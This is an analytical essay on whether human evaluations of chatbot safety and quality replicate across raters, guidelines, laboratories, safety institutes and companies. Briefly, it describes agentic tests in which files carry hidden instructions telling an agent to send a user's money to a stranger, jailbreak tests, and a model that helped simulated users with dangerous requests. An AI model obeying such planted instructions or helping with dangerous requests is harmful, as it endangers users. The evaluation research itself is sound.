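Every conversation in DICES came from one chatbot, so the dataset can't show whether a different panel would rank chatbots the same way. A panel that was uniformly stricter wouldn't change the ranking. But chatbots have different weaknesses, so the ranking could change if groups of raters disagree more about some kinds of content than others.

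There is some sign of this. When Homan and colleagues included experts' ratings of how harmful each conversation was, Indigenous raters' chance of saying "unsafe" rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, while White raters' chance rose by only 11 percentage points. The dataset has just ten Indigenous raters, which is too few to support a conclusion about Indigenous people, but the result is a reason to test several chatbots with several panels.

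### Nine tasks, collected again

Inel, Draws and Aroyo (2023), in *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, compared repeated rounds of ratings on nine labelling tasks. The evidence is indirect because none of the tasks involves chatbot safety, but it has the advantage of three to five separate rounds for each task. Five of the tasks asked raters which people, places, events or other concepts were relevant to a news video.

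| Task | Rounds | Agreement within a round | Similarity between rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts in news videos (five tasks) | 3, at least three months apart | 0.25–0.44 | Rank correlation 0.85–0.91 |
| Problems in product reviews | 5, a week apart | 0.20–0.41 | No significant difference in majority labels |
| Topics of tweets about disasters | 5, a week apart | 0.59–0.72 | No significant difference in majority labels |
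| Similarity of two words | 3, the first about 20 years earlier | 0.50–0.59 | Rank correlation 0.84–0.95 |
| Emotions in faces | 4, with raters from different places | 0.13–0.50 | Mostly weak correlations |

The news-video ratings show how a panel's average can repeat well even when its members disagree. If a single rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r at 0.40 and the 15 raters used in these tasks, the formula gives 6 / 6.6, or about 0.91. The observed correlation between rounds was 0.90 on the task covering all kinds of concept. For organisations, the hardest kind, r was about 0.28. The formula gives 0.85, and the observed correlations were 0.85 to 0.87.

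New rounds therefore matched old ones about as well as random samples from a single population would. This suggests that a second panel recruited in the same way as the first would give similar results, though the match may be partly due to raters who came back for later rounds. Small panels would replicate less well. With three raters instead of 15, the formula gives only 0.67.

The results for reviews and tweets are weaker evidence of stability than they look, because each task had only 20 texts. With so few, a significance test could detect only a large difference.

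Only the facial-expression task used substantially different populations of raters, and its scores were the least repeatable. It used an extended version of the data from Wong and colleagues, with a fourth, international panel that agreed least. Inel and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects the raters' varied backgrounds. That is plausible, but emotions in faces may also be unusually hard to label, and no one ran the other eight tasks with panels from several countries for comparison.

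The word-similarity task shows that a verdict can change without anyone making a mistake. In the original study, raters considered "Maradona" closely related to "football" and "Arafat" to "peace". About 20 years later, new raters gave both pairs very low scores. Opinions about what a chatbot should say could change in the same way, particularly on political topics.

### Do experts agree better?

Three studies from 2026 measured how well clinicians agree about chatbots' replies on mental health, and their results differed widely. Experts might be expected to agree more than crowd workers because they have similar training.

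In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had 27 doctors rate exchanges between chatbots and simulated users with conditions such as psychosis or depression. The doctors' ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.31. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, agreement among the three psychiatrists ranged from 0.087 for clarity about an AI's limits to 0.295 for active listening. Bentley and colleagues tested a suicide-safety evaluation called VERA-MH, and their clinicians' ratings had an alpha of 0.77.

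| | Jafari and colleagues | Bentley and colleagues | Weilnhammer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 3 psychiatrists | 6 clinicians from one company, 3 per conversation | 27 doctors recruited online |
| Items | 360 single replies | 90 conversations of up to 20 turns | 375 single exchanges, 104 with two or more raters |
| Scoring | Eight 5-point scales | 30 specific points, converted to categories on five dimensions | One slider from 1 to 10 |
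| Preparation | 90 minutes of joint practice | Training, practice and feedback between batches | Written instructions with examples |
| Statistic | Intraclass correlation, per scale | Krippendorff's alpha, all dimensions pooled | Intraclass correlation |
| Result | 0.087–0.295 | 0.77 | 0.31 |

Part of the gap is statistical, because Bentley and colleagues pooled five dimensions on which chatbots performed very differently. Clinicians gave the worst rating 54% of the time for confirming a user's risk, but only 1.5% of the time for detecting it. Raters who knew only that chatbots tend to confirm risk badly and detect it well would get a pooled alpha above zero, even if they couldn't tell one conversation from another.

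Pooling raises the correlation in the psychiatrists' data too, but only modestly. Their eight separate correlations average 0.21, and the pooled figure is 0.27. Pooling is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap to 0.77.

The intraclass correlation also falls when the replies being rated are similar in quality, because there is less real difference between them to detect. If the raters' errors have a variance of 1 and the true quality of the replies has a variance of 3, the correlation is 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. If the variance in true quality is only 0.25, the correlation is 0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.20, even though the raters are just as accurate.

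Jafari and colleagues' replies probably were much alike. The psychiatrists' overall averages were all between 3.6 and 4.2 out of 5, and a typical score was only about half a point from the three psychiatrists' mean for that reply. Bentley and colleagues' ratings were far more varied, with 31% in the best category, 34% in the middle one and 24% in the worst. (The rest were "not relevant".)

But spread can't be the whole explanation. Weilnhammer and colleagues chose exchanges from all ten levels of an automated judge's harm scale, and their doctors' agreement was still only 0.31. With 104 exchanges, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.47, still far below 0.77. The disagreement also isn't mostly due to some doctors being stricter overall, because the correlation between two doctors was still only 0.41 after the researchers subtracted each doctor's average score.

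The most likely remaining explanation is the rating form and how the raters were prepared. Weilnhammer and colleagues' doctors gave each reply a single number for overall safety, without seeing the earlier conversation or practising together. None of the ten who named a specialty was a psychiatrist. Bentley and colleagues' clinicians had a detailed form, whole conversations and regular feedback. No study has varied these features one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributes.

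The three clinicians sometimes disagreed seriously, even with the 0.77. They were unanimous on 336 of 450 ratings. In 63 of the 229 disagreements between two clinicians, one chose "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm", which was the most common combination.

All three figures also describe agreement within a single panel. None of the studies had a second panel rate the same items, and the contentment data show that good agreement in one place doesn't always carry over to another. Six colleagues with the same employer and training are a fairly uniform group, and nobody has checked whether clinicians elsewhere would agree with them.

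There is one hint that a new panel could change how chatbots compare. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study disagreed more about how clear GPT-5 was on an AI's limits than about how clear any other model was. The strictest psychiatrist gave nearly every reply a 2, so a panel of three people like that one would find the four models almost tied on this quality. Three people like the most lenient, whose scores ranged from 3 to 5, could well find differences.

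### Error or a real difference of opinion?

Developers usually treat disagreement among raters as error and average the ratings. This works if the raters share a standard and their mistakes cancel out. If their standards differ, a bigger panel gives a more precise average, but that average still depends on the mix of people, so a second team with a different mix will get a different result however many raters it hires.

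The psychiatrists' disagreements seem systematic rather than random. The most lenient psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4 for clarity about an AI's limits, and the strictest gave 163 of those a 2. Jafari and colleagues then interviewed all three and found that each approached clinical work differently. One asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and passed most replies that couldn't. Another cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and considered a safe but cold reply a failure. The strictest wanted replies to allow for users from very different cultures. The researchers conclude that more training wouldn't remove the disagreement, and might only teach raters to conform.

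This conclusion goes further than the evidence. Only one psychiatrist represented each approach, so the study can't separate the influence of a school of thought from personal habit. The interviews took place after the ratings, and people can give fluent reasons for choices they never made, as Wu's experiment with swapped replies showed. No rater judged the same reply twice, so the study also can't show how much of the disagreement came from raters being inconsistent in their own judgments.

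Jafari and colleagues also describe the harm scales inconsistently. The psychiatrist who was strictest on most qualities gave the highest harm scores, averaging above 4.7 out of 5. They take this as a sign of a consistently critical outlook, on the basis that high scores mean more harm, but they also describe 5 as the best score on every scale. An average that high for replies from mainstream chatbots is easier to believe if 5 means safest, in which case this psychiatrist was the most lenient of the three about harm.

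A better test would be to recruit several clinicians from each school and measure agreement within and between schools, as Wong and colleagues did with cities. If the schools differ, agreement should be clearly higher within them. If it is about the same, the disagreement is between individuals rather than schools. DICES has several people in each demographic group, and its results suggest both kinds of disagreement exist. Age and some combinations of ethnicity and gender seem to shift verdicts, but even in the lynching example, which was chosen for its large gap between groups, about a third of each group disagreed with the group's majority.

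Better agreement doesn't prove that the disagreement was error, either. The psychiatrists were split over whether a chatbot must remind users outright that it is an AI. Bentley and colleagues' scoring guide requires raters to mark a chatbot down if it gives no such reminder. Clinicians who think the reminder unnecessary can still apply the rule and agree with everyone else. That is fine for checking whether a chatbot follows a stated policy, but Bentley and colleagues have made the value judgment for the raters. Another team could write a guide with the opposite rule, get equally good agreement and reach a different verdict on the same chatbot.

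## Do the conclusions hold when another research group repeats the study?

When one research group repeats another's human evaluation of a language system, the raters nearly always judge quality, such as whether a text is fluent, informative or faithful to its source. These studies are only indirect evidence about safety, but they are relevant because safety evaluations use the same procedure. People score a machine's output using written guidelines, and researchers average the scores to compare systems. The studies are a better guide to what can go wrong in a safety evaluation than to how often it does. Unsafe replies are usually rarer than dull ones, so a safety score can depend on a few items, and people probably disagree more about harm than about grammar.

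### Six pairs of researchers, six sets of rules

Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023), in *Common Law Annotations*, simulated six laboratories writing guidelines for the same data. Twelve researchers, all of them co-authors, worked in pairs. They rated chatbot replies to short everyday dialogues from 1 to 5 on appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness. Every pair started from the same one-sentence definitions and followed the same steps:

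1. The partners discuss how to apply the definitions, then each rates the same 50 replies alone.
2. The team calculates kappa for each quality and averages the three values.
3. If the average is below 0.7, the partners spend 30 minutes comparing their ratings and settling the cases that divided them. They then rate the same 50 replies again in a new order.
4. Once they reach 0.7, they move on to 50 new replies, for at least two rounds and at most five.
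5. Each partner rates another 400 replies and drafts guidelines, and the pair merges the two drafts.

Groups 1 and 2 followed all of these steps. Groups 3 to 6 skipped the re-rating and got 50 new replies every time, whatever their kappa.

Only Groups 1 and 2 reached 0.7. That figure overstates their agreement, because they reached it on replies they had just discussed, and their agreement had dropped when they moved to new ones. On all three qualities, partners agreed more with each other than with the researchers in the other group. Agreement between groups was fairly high for appropriateness and much lower for information content. In the fourth round, one member of Group 5 had kappas of 0.01 to 0.09 on information content with the four researchers in Groups 3 and 6, but apparently 0.39 to 0.50 with the other three in Groups 4 and 5.

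The recorded discussions explain the split. Groups 3 and 6 counted only the new facts in the reply, while Groups 4 and 5 also considered the prompt and could give a short, generic reply a middling score if it suited the conversation. The groups split the same way on humanlikeness. Groups 3 and 6 ignored the context, so they could give a high score to a reply that copied a line from the prompt, while Groups 4 and 5 scored such a reply badly.

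These choices changed the ranking of the chatbots. In each group's published average ratings, OpenAI's GPT-3 came first of ten for information content in Group 4 and second from last in Group 6. (The ten included replies written by people.) On appropriateness, where the groups had similar ideas, GPT-3 came first in five groups and second in the other.

### The best agreement and the oddest guidelines

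Lee and colleagues then gave each group's guidelines to crowd workers, who rated the same 400 replies. To qualify, a worker had to reach an average kappa above 0.7 with the group's researchers on a trial batch. The workers' agreement with each other was much lower:

| Crowd workers compared | Appropriateness | Information | Humanlikeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both using Group 1's guidelines | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
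| Both using Group 2's guidelines | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| One using Group 1's, one using Group 2's | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Same guidelines, average for Groups 3–6 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Different guidelines, average for Groups 3–6 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Using different guidelines reduced agreement between workers most on humanlikeness. It made little difference on appropriateness in Groups 3 to 6. On information content, workers using Group 1's or Group 2's guidelines hardly agreed even with others using the same guidelines. The numbers are also uncertain because only three workers qualified for Group 1 and four for Group 2.

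Group 4's workers agreed with one another by far the most on information content (0.54) and humanlikeness (0.56), so by the usual standard their guidelines were the best of the six. But on information content, Group 4's workers agreed with those of Groups 3, 5 and 6 at only 0.15 to 0.20, less than those three groups agreed with one another.

This may be because Group 4's guidelines based all three scores on nearly the same checks: whether the reply made sense, related to the conversation, and added or repeated information. One chatbot's averages on the three qualities were 2.65, 2.63 and 2.65. The raters may have agreed so well because they were scoring a single general impression three times. As with the contentment labels, good agreement within one group did not reveal the problem.

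High agreement can reflect only a local convention, because kappa rises when both raters follow the same rule, even an arbitrary one. Two people who decide to call every reply of four or more sentences informative will agree almost perfectly. Lee and colleagues compare the process to common law, in which each country builds up its own precedents. They also suggest that raising agreement within a group can reduce agreement between groups. Their evidence for that is weaker, because they describe agreement among Groups 3 to 6 as low throughout and don't show that it fell. The discussions may just have failed to bring the groups closer.

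Sharing the written guidelines may not fully solve the problem. The researchers in Groups 4 and 5 agreed well about information content, but crowd workers using their guidelines had a kappa of only 0.17. Evidently, the guidelines left out some of the researchers' shared understanding, or the workers didn't apply it.

Only Group 5's guidelines mentioned offensive or aggressive replies, and they told raters to lower the appropriateness score for them. Under Group 2's rules, an insulting reply that answered the question, stayed on topic and followed smoothly would earn full marks.

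### Most published evaluations can't be repeated

ReproHum, a British-funded project, had laboratories around the world repeat published human evaluations under a common plan to try to measure how often the results hold up. The project calls these repeats "reproductions", although they collect new ratings.

The first obstacle was finding evaluations to repeat. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, started with 177 papers from two leading publication venues in language technology. They set aside 61, mostly because these reported no new human evaluation. Fewer than 5% of the remaining 116 gave enough public information for a repeat, so the team wrote to the authors. For 71 papers the authors never replied, for 16 they couldn't supply the materials, and for eight they stopped answering. Missing information ruled out these 95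 papers. The team dropped one more as too unlike the rest, and could complete the description of at least one experiment for only 15 of the remaining 20.

The team then chose six experiments and found flaws in five. *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) lists reporting mistakes, errors in scripts and improvised interference while experiments were running. The team also checked 20 random papers, and again only 5% had enough public information. The number of raters was clear for 14 of the 26 experiments in those papers.

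After this, the project stopped trying to repeat experiments exactly. When a detail was missing, the organisers agreed on a substitute, and both laboratories repeating that experiment used it. This is a reasonable compromise, but a repeat could now fail because of the substitute.

The selection also limits what ReproHum can show about safety. The team excluded evaluations that needed specialists such as doctors or would cost more than $2,000 in rater payments. These criteria would have ruled out the psychiatrists' and clinicians' ratings of mental-health chatbots.

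### How far apart are two scores?

ReproHum measures the distance between an original score and its repeats with a corrected coefficient of variation, CV\*. Belz (2025), in *QRA++*, defines it as:

CV\* = (1 + 1/(4n)) × s\* / |m|

Here n is the number of scores, m is their mean, and s\* is their standard deviation, adjusted for small samples. The project reports the result multiplied by 100. With only two scores, this is almost exactly the difference between them as a percentage of their mean. If one laboratory finds 75.3% of a system's outputs acceptable and another finds 68.7%, the difference is 6.6 points, the mean is 72, and CV\* is about 9. For scales that start at 1, the formula reproduces the published values only if 1 is first subtracted from every score.

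The project calls a CV\* of up to about 10 good, 10 to 30 medium and anything higher poor. These bands describe the project's results so far, and no decision about a system depends on them. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) lists 8 good results, 13 medium and 5 poor from three years of repeat studies.

CV\* suits average quality scores better than counts of rare events. Suppose one laboratory finds that 1% of a chatbot's replies are unsafe and another finds 2%. CV\* is 66, which is poor. If they report the same results as 99% and 98% safe, CV\* is 1, which is excellent. The worst value in the project's list, 149.72, came from an experiment in which raters counted redundancies. Several systems had no redundancies in the original experiment and about ten in the repeat.

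### What the repeats confirmed

The project also checks whether each repeat ranks each pair of systems in the same order as the original study. It reports these results for each study but gives no overall total. The partner laboratories' results in the 2025 overview and in Belz and Thomson (2024), *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, add up to 116 pairwise rankings confirmed (115 under a looser way of scoring one study) and 38 not confirmed, a success rate of 75%. Guessing would get about half right. In 11 of the 22 repeats, every ranking held.

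A 75% success rate doesn't mean that a quarter of the original conclusions were wrong. The rate doesn't account for statistical significance, so a swap between two nearly equal systems counts as a failure. It also gives more weight to studies with more systems, since a study with seven systems contributes 21 pairwise rankings and a study with two contributes one.

Hosking and Lapata's 2021 test of paraphrasing systems is one of the studies that clearly replicated. Raters saw two paraphrases and chose the one closer in meaning to the original text, which gave each system a score from −100 to 100. The best system scored 58 in the original study and 57 in repeats at Heidelberg University and the University of Illinois Chicago. The worst scored −39 in the original study and −46 and −45 in the repeats. Both laboratories confirmed all six rankings.

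A 2022 study by Reif and colleagues fared much worse. Raters used a slider from 0 to 100 to judge how well six systems kept a sentence's meaning while changing its style. The system that scored highest in the original, at about 90, came last in a repeat at Charles University in Prague, at 46. Only 6 of the 15 pairs of systems kept their order. Five of the original scores were within five points of each other, which made some changes in order likely but can't explain a fall of 44 points. The organisers also had language models rate the same outputs, but the disputed system's score of 66 was roughly midway between the two human scores and so didn't show which was right. Each study used only six raters, and the organisers suggest that both panels' scores may be inaccurate.

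A single repeat can mislead as well. Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, had three doctoral students rank explanations of fact-checks by how well they covered the important points. The students agreed poorly with each other (an alpha of 0.35), but their average rankings put the three sources of explanations in the same order as the original study, with the human-written ones first. When a second laboratory, at Peking University, repeated the experiment, the human-written explanations ranked last. With only one of these repeats, the project would have reported either full confirmation or near-complete failure.

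Scores can also shift a lot without changing the ranking. In one original study, raters scored the readability of three sets of questions and answers for children's stories, and the averages were 4.95, 4.71 and 4.08 out of 5. A team in Bucharest got 4.71, 4.52 and 4.17, and a laboratory at the University of Twente got 4.38, 3.85 and 3.14. The Twente raters were much stricter, but the ranking was the same in all three studies.

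For a safety evaluation with a pass mark, such a shift can matter more than the ranking. In the experiment closest to safety, evaluators judged whether statements generated by three systems were socially acceptable. The original scores were 75.3%, 74.7% and 74.7%, and a repeat at the University of Cape Town got 68.7%, 68.3% and 65.3%. Belz and Thomson count two of three rankings as confirmed, and the third was a tie in the original, so no system overtook another. But with a pass mark of 70%, all three systems would have passed the original evaluation and failed the repeat.

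### Noisy ratings, stable averages

In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) repeated their own study of ten chatbots. Crowd workers chatted with several of them and, after each conversation, rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with seven statements, such as "The conversation with the chatbot was interesting".

Each worker also talked to a deliberately broken chatbot that gave random, garbled replies, without being told it was broken. The researchers dropped anyone who didn't rate it significantly below the others, which removed 31% of workers in the first run and 44% in the second. This check tests whether workers can tell good replies from terrible ones, without requiring them to agree with other raters. They then standardised each remaining worker's scores by subtracting that person's average and dividing by their standard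 deviation, so that harsh and lenient workers counted equally.

Individual ratings were noisy. The correlation between two workers who rated the same set of chatbots was most often between 0.6 and 0.7, so one worker's ratings explained less than half the variation in the other's. Some of this disagreement was legitimate, because workers chose their own topics and had different conversations. But the ten chatbots' overall scores correlated at 0.969 between the two runs. Scores from a third run, in which the researchers set the topic, correlated at 0.984 with those from the first.

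The correlation of 0.969 depends heavily on the choice of chatbots. Six had clearly positive scores in the first run and four had negative ones, with a wide gap between the two clusters. If the order within each cluster had been random in the second run, the correlation would still have averaged about 0.84. Significance tests are more informative. At the usual 5% level, they gave the same conclusion in both runs for 82% of pairs, but a developer would have drawn a different conclusion from the second run for the other 18%. Scores for whether a chatbot seemed robotic were also less stable than the others, with a correlation of 0.646.

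### When averaging helps and when it doesn't

The measured gap between chatbots A and B has three parts:

measured gap = true gap + (shared bias towards A − shared bias towards B) + random error

Collecting more ratings reduces only the random error. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and each of two chatbots gets 100 independent ratings, the standard error of the gap between their average ratings is about 3.5 points. With 1,000 ratings each, it falls to about 1.1. The smaller study could easily miss a true gap of 5 points, but the larger one would almost always detect it.

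A bias that affects both chatbots equally, such as uniform strictness, cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Ji and colleagues cite an Amazon competition in which employees rated the chatbots 20% lower than ordinary users did, although the two groups' scores correlated at 0.93. But if the guidelines lead raters to favour long replies, and this gives A an extra 5 points over B, those 5 points remain however many people rate. Hiring more raters under Group 6's guidelines would make the estimate of GPT-3's low information score more precise, but it wouldn't bring the score closer to Group 4's.

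Ji and colleagues' two runs couldn't have revealed a bias of this kind, because both used the same statements, crowd platform and filter. To detect one, a second group would have to write its own guidelines from the same definition, as Lee and colleagues' pairs did, and apply them to the same chatbots.

Standardising scores also has a drawback for safety work, because it removes information about how good the chatbots are in absolute terms. If every chatbot in a study became twice as dangerous, the standardised scores might hardly change. A developer who needs to know whether a chatbot is safe enough to release still has to decide how strict the raters should be.

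## Do results match when several institutes or companies test the same chatbot?

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes to test advanced AI models. Since 2024, an international network of these institutes has run three joint exercises. In the first, three institutes gave one model the same tests and compared their scores, but no people rated the answers. The other two used human raters, but the institutes divided the languages among themselves, so it is hard to tell whether two institutes would have rated the same answer the same way.

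### One maths test, three scores

*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* (2024), by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes a pilot by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. Each tested Meta's open model Llama-3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. All three gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same examples. Their scores still differed by more than five percentage points.

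Singapore's institute measured 89.9% accuracy on the 1,319 maths problems in the GSM8K test set, well below the others. The teams shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes. One was output parsing, in which a program picks the final answer out of the model's reply. The other was the token limit, which caps the length of the reply and can cut the model off before it reaches an answer. After the fix, Singapore had 96.2%, the United States 96.4% and the United Kingdom 94.8%. The correction changed Singapore's result on about 83 problems, although the model was no better at maths.

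The remaining gap between the British and American scores is about 21 problems. The British team used different worked examples, which may explain it.

A maths problem has a right answer, so the teams could read a transcript and see that the program had marked it wrongly. If they had instead found a five-point gap in the share of unsafe replies, bugs like these might have caused some of it, but raters with different standards might also have caused some, and debugging would not remove that part. The pilot also shows how easily an error can go unnoticed in a single study. A score of 89.9% is plausible, and Singapore's team had little reason to doubt it until they saw the other two scores.

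The teams deliberately varied their prompts on a second test, SQuAD2.0. This test asks questions about short passages, some of which don't contain the answer. Its F1 score combines precision and recall.

| Institute | Worked examples | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | None | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |

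The British score is closer to what the model does with little help, and the American score is closer to what it can do with a lot, so none of these scores is a mistake. Two safety evaluations could differ for the same reason if one team put more effort into its prompts, and both would still be accurate measurements.

Joint testing doesn't always involve this kind of comparison. When the US and UK AI Safety Institutes evaluated OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024, they ran what they called "separate but complementary tests". This let them test more things, but it didn't give either institute a second measurement of the same thing.

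### One institute per language

The network's second exercise used human raters. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine participants tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The full set had 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules), though only part of it was used for some languages. Singapore's institute collected the replies. The participating institutes each labelled the replies in one to three languages, marking whether each reply was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. A third language model, used as an automated judge, also labelled the replies.

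Human labelers judged 85.1% of Model A's replies acceptable on average, and 73.7% of Model B's. Vij and colleagues don't reveal which model is which, so an outsider who repeated the exercise would have to guess which scores to compare.

The comparison between the two models is fairly sound, because the same people labelled both in each language. If the Kenyan annotators were strict, they were presumably strict with both, and their strictness cancels out of the difference. The comparison between languages has no such protection. Vij and colleagues conclude that safeguards in other languages lag slightly behind those in English, but each language's score has two parts:

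measured rate = model's true rate in that language + leniency of that institute's annotators

Because only one institute tested each language, the scores can't separate how safe the models are in a language from how strict its annotators are. For example, the models' acceptability in French and English differed by only about one percentage point. The models may be about equally safe in both languages, but the scores would look the same if the models were five points safer in French and the French annotators were five or six points stricter.

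The annotators did differ in at least some cases. When one prompt asked how a rogue agent had learned to disable copyright enforcement, the model gave similar replies in English and French. The English annotator thought the reply was too vague to act on, but the French annotator thought it was detailed enough. Differences in national law can also change a label. Canada's institute, which labelled the Cantonese replies, considered a request involving T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* harmless because his copyright in Canada expired 50 years after his death. An annotator in France, where copyright usually lasts 70 years, could reasonably have called it an infringement.

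Vij and colleagues examined cases where a reply was acceptable in one language but its counterpart in another was not, and they attribute over 80% of these mismatches to real differences in what the model wrote. But the remaining mismatches can still account for the whole gap between two languages' shares of acceptable replies, because mismatches in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose 100 of 700 prompts get different labels in two languages. If 80 of these come from the model and are split evenly between the languages, they add nothing to the gap. If the other 20 come from one institute being stricter, they all lower the same language's share, by almost three percentage points.

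Surprisingly, English replies about privacy were rated acceptable less often than those in the best other language, by about 8 points for Model A and 14 for Model B. The models may give out personal information more readily in English, but stricter English annotators would produce the same pattern. Privacy was also the category in which the English annotators disagreed most with the automated judge, typically over replies that opened with a warning and then helped anyway. The institutes could have checked whether some annotators were stricter by having every team label the same hundred English replies, which most of their annotators could presumably read.

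### The Japanese labels

The human and automated labels differed most in Japanese, at 18.9%, followed by Telugu at 15.0% and Mandarin at 10.6%. It isn't obvious what these figures count. The summary gives 8.3% for French, while the French team reports that people and the judge agreed on acceptability for 97% of tasks and disagreed more often about what counted as a refusal. The Japanese team published its full counts for 400 prompts on crime, privacy and intellectual property:

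| | Rejected by the judge | Rejected by people | Different verdict on acceptability | Different verdict on acceptability or refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 41 | 81 | 40 | 125 |
| Model 2 | 11 | 30 | 19 | 93 |

Across both models, people and the judge disagreed on 7% of replies when only acceptability counts, and on 27% when refusals count as well. People found about twice as many unacceptable replies from Model 1 as the judge did, and nearly three times as many from Model 2, but both ranked Model 2 as safer.

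The disagreement was also one-sided. People rejected all 52 replies that the judge had rejected, and agreed with all 217 of its refusal labels. The judge may make mistakes in only one direction, but the annotators could also see its verdicts and the model's name while they worked. If seeing a rejection tended to make them accept it, the table understates how often they would otherwise have disagreed with the judge. The Japanese team recommends hiding this information in future.

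The prompts in this test were in Japanese, but 62% of the outputs were in English. The "Japanese" score is therefore partly a score for English text that Japanese annotators read.

Vij and colleagues acknowledge that annotators sometimes changed their labels when they looked at a prompt again. This fits retests on offensive language and hate speech, in which individual raters changed about a quarter of their answers. The institutes also refined their definitions during the labelling and added a "not applicable" category, so early labels may have followed slightly different rules from later ones. Most languages had few annotators and little cross-checking.

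### The runs in Japan and Australia

Japan and Australia also ran the tests themselves, in Japanese and Mandarin, with the same settings but slightly different computing environments. These runs are closer to a replication because a second institute generated its own replies to the same prompts. The exercise's main findings don't include how closely they matched Singapore's.

Japan's institute does give some results. Attacks on Model 1 succeeded much more often in Japanese than in English (63.7% against 26.3%). On another set, AnswerCarefully, the automated judge accepted 91.7% of Model 1's replies in Japanese and 89.6% in English. The Japanese team suggests that the model may be slightly safer in Japanese, but warns that the set is small. It has 48 prompts, so the difference is one reply (44 accepted against 43), and it could easily vanish if the institute asked the questions again.

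Singapore's institute repeated some of its own tests, with three runs in English and two in Japanese. It judged the results "sufficiently consistent" and used a single run for everything else. Vij and colleagues recommend several runs for every language next time.

### When the chatbot can act

The third exercise tested agents, which are models that can use software tools as well as write replies. Singapore led one strand, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led another, on cybersecurity (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*). The first strand had 158 tasks in nine languages. Some were direct requests to do something harmful. In others the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. A third group of tasks was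 easy to handle carelessly, such as posting a batch of tweets when one contained a password.

The institutes removed one source of variation before they started. In some of the original tests, a language model had simulated the tools, so the same action by the agent could have different results each time. Seah and colleagues replaced the language model with ordinary programs that imitated real tools.

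Scoring an agent requires more decisions than scoring a reply. Annotators read the whole sequence of actions and chose from a list of ways to pass or fail. Refusing a harmful task counted as a pass and refusing a harmless one as a failure, so the pass rate combines safety with usefulness. An agent that became more cautious could improve on the harmful tasks, get worse on the harmless ones and keep the same score.

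Technical failures also affect the score. Annotators marked a task "NA" if they couldn't tell whether the agent would have behaved safely, for instance because a tool had failed. The published formulas count these tasks in the total for the pass rate but not for the rate of disagreement with the judges. Suppose an agent passes 100 of the 158 tasks, fails 40 and gets "NA" on 18. Its pass rate is 63%, but it would be 71% if the "NA" tasks were left out. A second institute with more reliable software could therefore report a higher pass rate even if the agent behaved the same way.

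Seah and colleagues applied several lessons from the multilingual exercise, including a second automated judge and more detailed annotations. But annotators could still consult the judges' verdicts, and participants again analysed their own languages. France and South Korea ran variations of the tests. A variation can show how sensitive a result is to the set-up, but if the result differs, either the changed set-up or the change of institute could be the cause.

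### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results that August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside four of its own models, including o3 and o4-mini, which reason at length before they answer. Anthropic used a different set of tests, many of them long simulated conversations.

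This was not a replication, because neither company repeated the other's tests on the same model and compared results. OpenAI also warned against treating the results as "apples-to-apples comparisons". It had developed some of the prompts by looking for weaknesses in its own models, so another company's model could do well simply because it had different weaknesses.

The two sets of results can still be compared loosely, and they differ on o4-mini. In OpenAI's main jailbreaking test, o4-mini was among the models that generally resisted well. In Anthropic's tests, it was much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help a simulated user with dangerous requests, according to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an online summary of Anthropic's half. Both results may be right, because OpenAI's test mostly disguised a harmful question with a trick, while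 Anthropic's put the model in longer conversations, sometimes with instructions that encouraged it to be permissive. But the graders also differed, and without a shared test nobody can tell how much that contributed.

Most of the grading was automated, and both companies reported problems with it. OpenAI's jailbreaking test asked each model 60 forbidden questions, disguised in about 20 ways, and a program scored how harmful the replies were. The Claude models did slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's researchers then read many of the failures and concluded that most of the gap came from grading errors.

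In one case, a landlord asked for help turning away families, old people and people with disabilities. Sonnet 4 refused bluntly, which the grader counted as a success. Opus 4 told the landlord to judge all applicants by the same legal criteria, such as income and rental history, and the grader counted that as a failure. The grader often missed polite redirections like this, and the Claude models used them more.

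OpenAI's way of summarising the scores may have made these errors more damaging. Its main measure is the average score over the 10% of attempts with the most harmful results. If the grader's own scores determine which attempts those are, its false alarms will end up in that 10%. Suppose a model answers all 1,200 prompts safely, but the grader wrongly marks 36 of the replies as completely harmful. The model would score 0.97 out of 1 averaged over every reply, but only 0.70 averaged over the worst 120.

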